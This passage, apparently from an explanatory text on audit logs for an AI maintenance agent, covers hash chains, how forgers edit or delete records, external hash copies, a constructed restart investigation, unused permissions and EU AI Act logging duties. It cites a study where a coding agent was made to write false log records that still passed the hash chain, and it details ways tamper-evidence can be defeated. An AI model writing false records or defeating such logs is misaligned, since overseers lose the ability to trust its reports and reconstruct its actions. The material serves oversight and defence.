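A log that the agent can't edit may still be open to an administrator or an intruder. A hash chain makes edits easier to detect. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so its own hash depends on everything earlier. The broker's records of the restart could look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

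| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12:01:10, issued grant 83 for one restart of replica 14 | `5d20` | `a41f` |
| 2 | 12:01:14, restarted replica 14 under grant 83 | `a41f` | `7c09` |
| 3 | 12:02:05, replica 14 served a customer page three times | `7c09` | `e2b6` |

If somebody changes "replica 14" to "replica 9" in record 2, that record's hash becomes, say, `1b88`, but record 3 still contains the old hash, `7c09`. Anyone who recomputes the hashes finds that the chain breaks between the two records.

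A careful forger would then put `1b88` into record 3, which changes that record's hash too, and continue this way to the end of the log. Redoing 10,000 records would take about half a second at the roughly 48 microseconds per record that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured.

Deleting the newest records is even simpler. If someone deletes the last of three records, the first two still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted records at ten positions in a 10,000-record log, and the chain revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last record, because no later record contained that record's hash.

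Storing a copy of the latest hash on another machine solves both problems. In the example, the broker sends the number of records and the latest hash to the monitor, which runs on a separate machine. If the monitor holds "3, `e2b6`", a shortened or rewritten log won't match. Records written since the last copy can still be changed or deleted without detection, so the broker should send a new copy after every restart.

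If the broker also signs each record with a private key, an intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the key can't forge a replacement. Signatures don't reveal a missing final record, and an intruder who controls the broker can use its key. A separate log server that accepts new records but refuses edits and deletions protects the records the broker sent before the intrusion, but any the broker sends afterwards are untrustworthy.

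None of these measures ensures that a record is true. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding agent aider and made it write false records. These records omitted a reply in 14 runs and included an invented sentence in 14 others, and the chain was valid in all 28 runs.

Who needs to keep the outside copy of the log depends on who might falsify it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that readers of a log kept on the operator's own systems still have to trust the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest publishing the hashes on a public blockchain when two companies disagree and never chose a neutral record-keeper. They estimate this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network, with one hash published for every 100 events. The maintenance agent needs only an internal audit, for which they say a hash chain and write-once storage are enough.

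### Reconstructing the restart

The engineer can now work backwards from the customer's complaint. In the constructed case, she proceeds as follows:

1. The log of the system that runs the replicas shows that replica 14 stopped at 12:01:14, when the customer lost her basket.
2. The broker's record 2 has the same time and replica, and names grant 83. The monitor's copy of the latest hash matches, so nobody has altered the broker's log since.
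3. Record 1 shows that the broker issued the grant after its own health check failed. No person approved it.
4. The launcher's record for run 4127 gives the manifest's hash. The engineer finds the archived version with that hash and confirms that it let the agent send requests to the broker.
5. The policy engine's log contains one refusal from the same run. At 12:00:52 the agent tried to read the database's configuration file.
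6. The proxy's stored text shows that the model had just read an error message naming that file. The message came from the web service's own database software, and the engineer finds no planted instruction.

The agent was authorised to restart the replica, which had failed its health check. The customer lost her shopping basket because the replica kept it only in memory. Storing baskets outside the replica's memory would fix this without changing the agent's permissions.

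A claim about many actions, such as "every restart in September had a valid grant", is harder to establish than a claim about one. Zhao gives such claims three verdicts. One restart without a grant contradicts the claim, provided the log of grants is complete. The claim is supported only if evidence shows that the logs captured every restart and that each one had a grant. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

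Zhao constructs an example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation, but the server that issues grants had no grant for it. This contradicts Zhao's precise version of the claim, because the firm's policy requires a grant naming the recipient and the attachment. The firm had lost the server's log for the hour when another email was sent. The auditor can't call that email a violation, because a grant may have existed.

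### Finding permissions that nobody uses

The same records can show where a manifest is too broad. The gap between what an agent is allowed to do and what its job needs tends to grow over time, a pattern often called permission drift.

The owners measure it by counting how often each rule in the manifest matched a request. The counts below are invented and cover 90 days, or 8,640 runs. The last two entries are later additions to the manifest.

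| Permission | Use in 90 days | Sensible change |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch `/replicas/*` from the metrics server | Every run, always for replicas 1 to 20 | Allow only those 20 addresses |
| Read `/srv/web/logs` | Every run, but never its `archive` folder | Deny the `archive` folder |
| Connect to the old metrics server | None | Remove |
| Read `/srv/web/certificates` | None | Require a grant |

The last two permissions have the same count but need different treatment. The old metrics server has shut down, but the agent still needs the certificates, though only when one expires and replicas start to fail. If this happens at random, once a year on average, the chance of seeing no use in 90 days is e<sup>−90/365</sup>, or about 78%. The owners would have to wait three years for a 95% chance of seeing at least one use.

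If the owners removed the permission entirely, they would discover the mistake during an outage. It is safer to remove it from the manifest but leave it inside the ceiling, so the agent can still obtain it through a grant. The owners can also rehearse rare faults on a test copy of the service and count the permissions the agent uses there.

Usage counts have other limits. A permission counts as used even if only an attacker has used it. The kernel doesn't normally record the file reads it permits, so the owners need to turn on file auditing or count the requests that pass through the policy engine.

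Checking the configuration alone seems a weak alternative. Zhao reports results from CatchBench, a benchmark he helped to create that tests whether simple rules can identify agents with more permissions than they need. One set of rules, based on published security guidance, scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601. For the one group of agents labelled by comparing declared permissions with those actually used, the rules scored 0.570 and flagging everything scored 0.574, so the rules did not help to find unused permissions.

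### Storage, secrets and personal data

The records are small, at 512 bytes each in Bindschaedler and colleagues' synthetic tests. If each run of the maintenance agent produced 40 records of that size, they would fill about 2 MB a day. The text sent to the model would take far more space, about 77 MB a day or 28 GB a year at the maximum of 1,920 calls a day and roughly 40 KB per call. Storing that much is manageable for one agent but not trivial for hundreds.

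Privacy is a bigger problem than storage. The stored text includes web logs, which may contain customers' names, addresses and search terms. Tool results can contain passwords. The proxy's placeholders keep the agent's own credentials out of the text, but they can't remove a password that another program wrote to a log.

Deleting a record would break the hash chain, so Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents, store them separately and put only their hash in the chain. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar system that clears contents when their retention period ends but keeps the rows, so the chain stays valid.

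Both methods have pitfalls. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each event's key is derived from a key for its whole batch, so destroying one event's key achieves nothing while the batch key survives. They don't claim that destroying keys satisfies data-protection law. A hash can reveal short contents such as a phone number, because someone could hash every possible number until one matched. Adding a random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the owners delete that value along with the contents.

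The owners can keep different parts of the log for different lengths of time. They might keep the model's input for six months and the short records for two years. They could keep the daily counts of each permission's use even longer, since those counts contain no personal data and help to identify permissions that are rarely needed.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on a system's purpose. The category covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in certain regulated products under Annex I. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system after its release. The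 Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. They include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

*Article 19*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, sets a different rule. Providers are those who develop a system, or have one developed, and market it or put it into service under their own name. Article 26 sets a similar minimum for deployers, the organisations that use such systems.

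These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

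The maintenance agent is probably not covered, because restarting copies of an ordinary web service isn't one of the listed uses. If the service belonged to critical infrastructure, coverage would depend on whether the agent was a safety component. The regulation's preamble excludes systems intended only for purposes such as automation or service efficiency, but an agent meant to prevent danger to people or property could qualify.

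For covered systems, Article 12 leaves much of the design open. It doesn't require the log to have an independent writer or protection against tampering, so a log written entirely by the harness might meet its wording. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. That is an interpretation of the law, and Article 12 doesn't mention delegation.
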